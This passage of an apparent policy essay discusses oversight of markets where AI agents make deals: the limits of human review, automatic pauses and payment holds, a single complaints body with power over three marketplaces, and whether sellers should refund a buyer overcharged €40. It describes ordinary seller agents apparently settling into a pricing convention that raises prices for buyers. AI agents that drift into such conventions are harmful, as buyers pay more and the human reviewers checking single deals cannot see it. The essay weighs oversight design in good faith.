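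People cannot review every deal. If agents make a million deals a day and a person needs five minutes to check one, the market would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing one deal in a thousand would take about ten people, but each of them would see a buyer who paid €380 with a valid token and find nothing wrong. Those ten people would do better to compare prices across the market each week. Between these comparisons, automatic pauses and delayed payments can handle fast failures, though they inconvenience users, such as a seller who needs the money during a two-day hold.

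Balancing the benefits of central order against the risks of concentrated power is harder, because dividing the powers can mean Ana has to go from one office to another. A reasonable compromise is to divide them but give her a single place to complain. That body would need the authority to demand records from all three marketplaces and to refer a harmful convention to whoever sets the terms, who would then have to change it or explain publicly why not. A rule that applied to all three would also keep a marketplace that dropped the convention from losing its sellers to the other two.

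Even this arrangement might not get Ana her €40 back. Ben and the other sellers did nothing wrong by using ordinary agents, and many have already spent the money. Unless someone established the convention on purpose, it seems fairer to change it for future sales than to make the sellers pay refunds.
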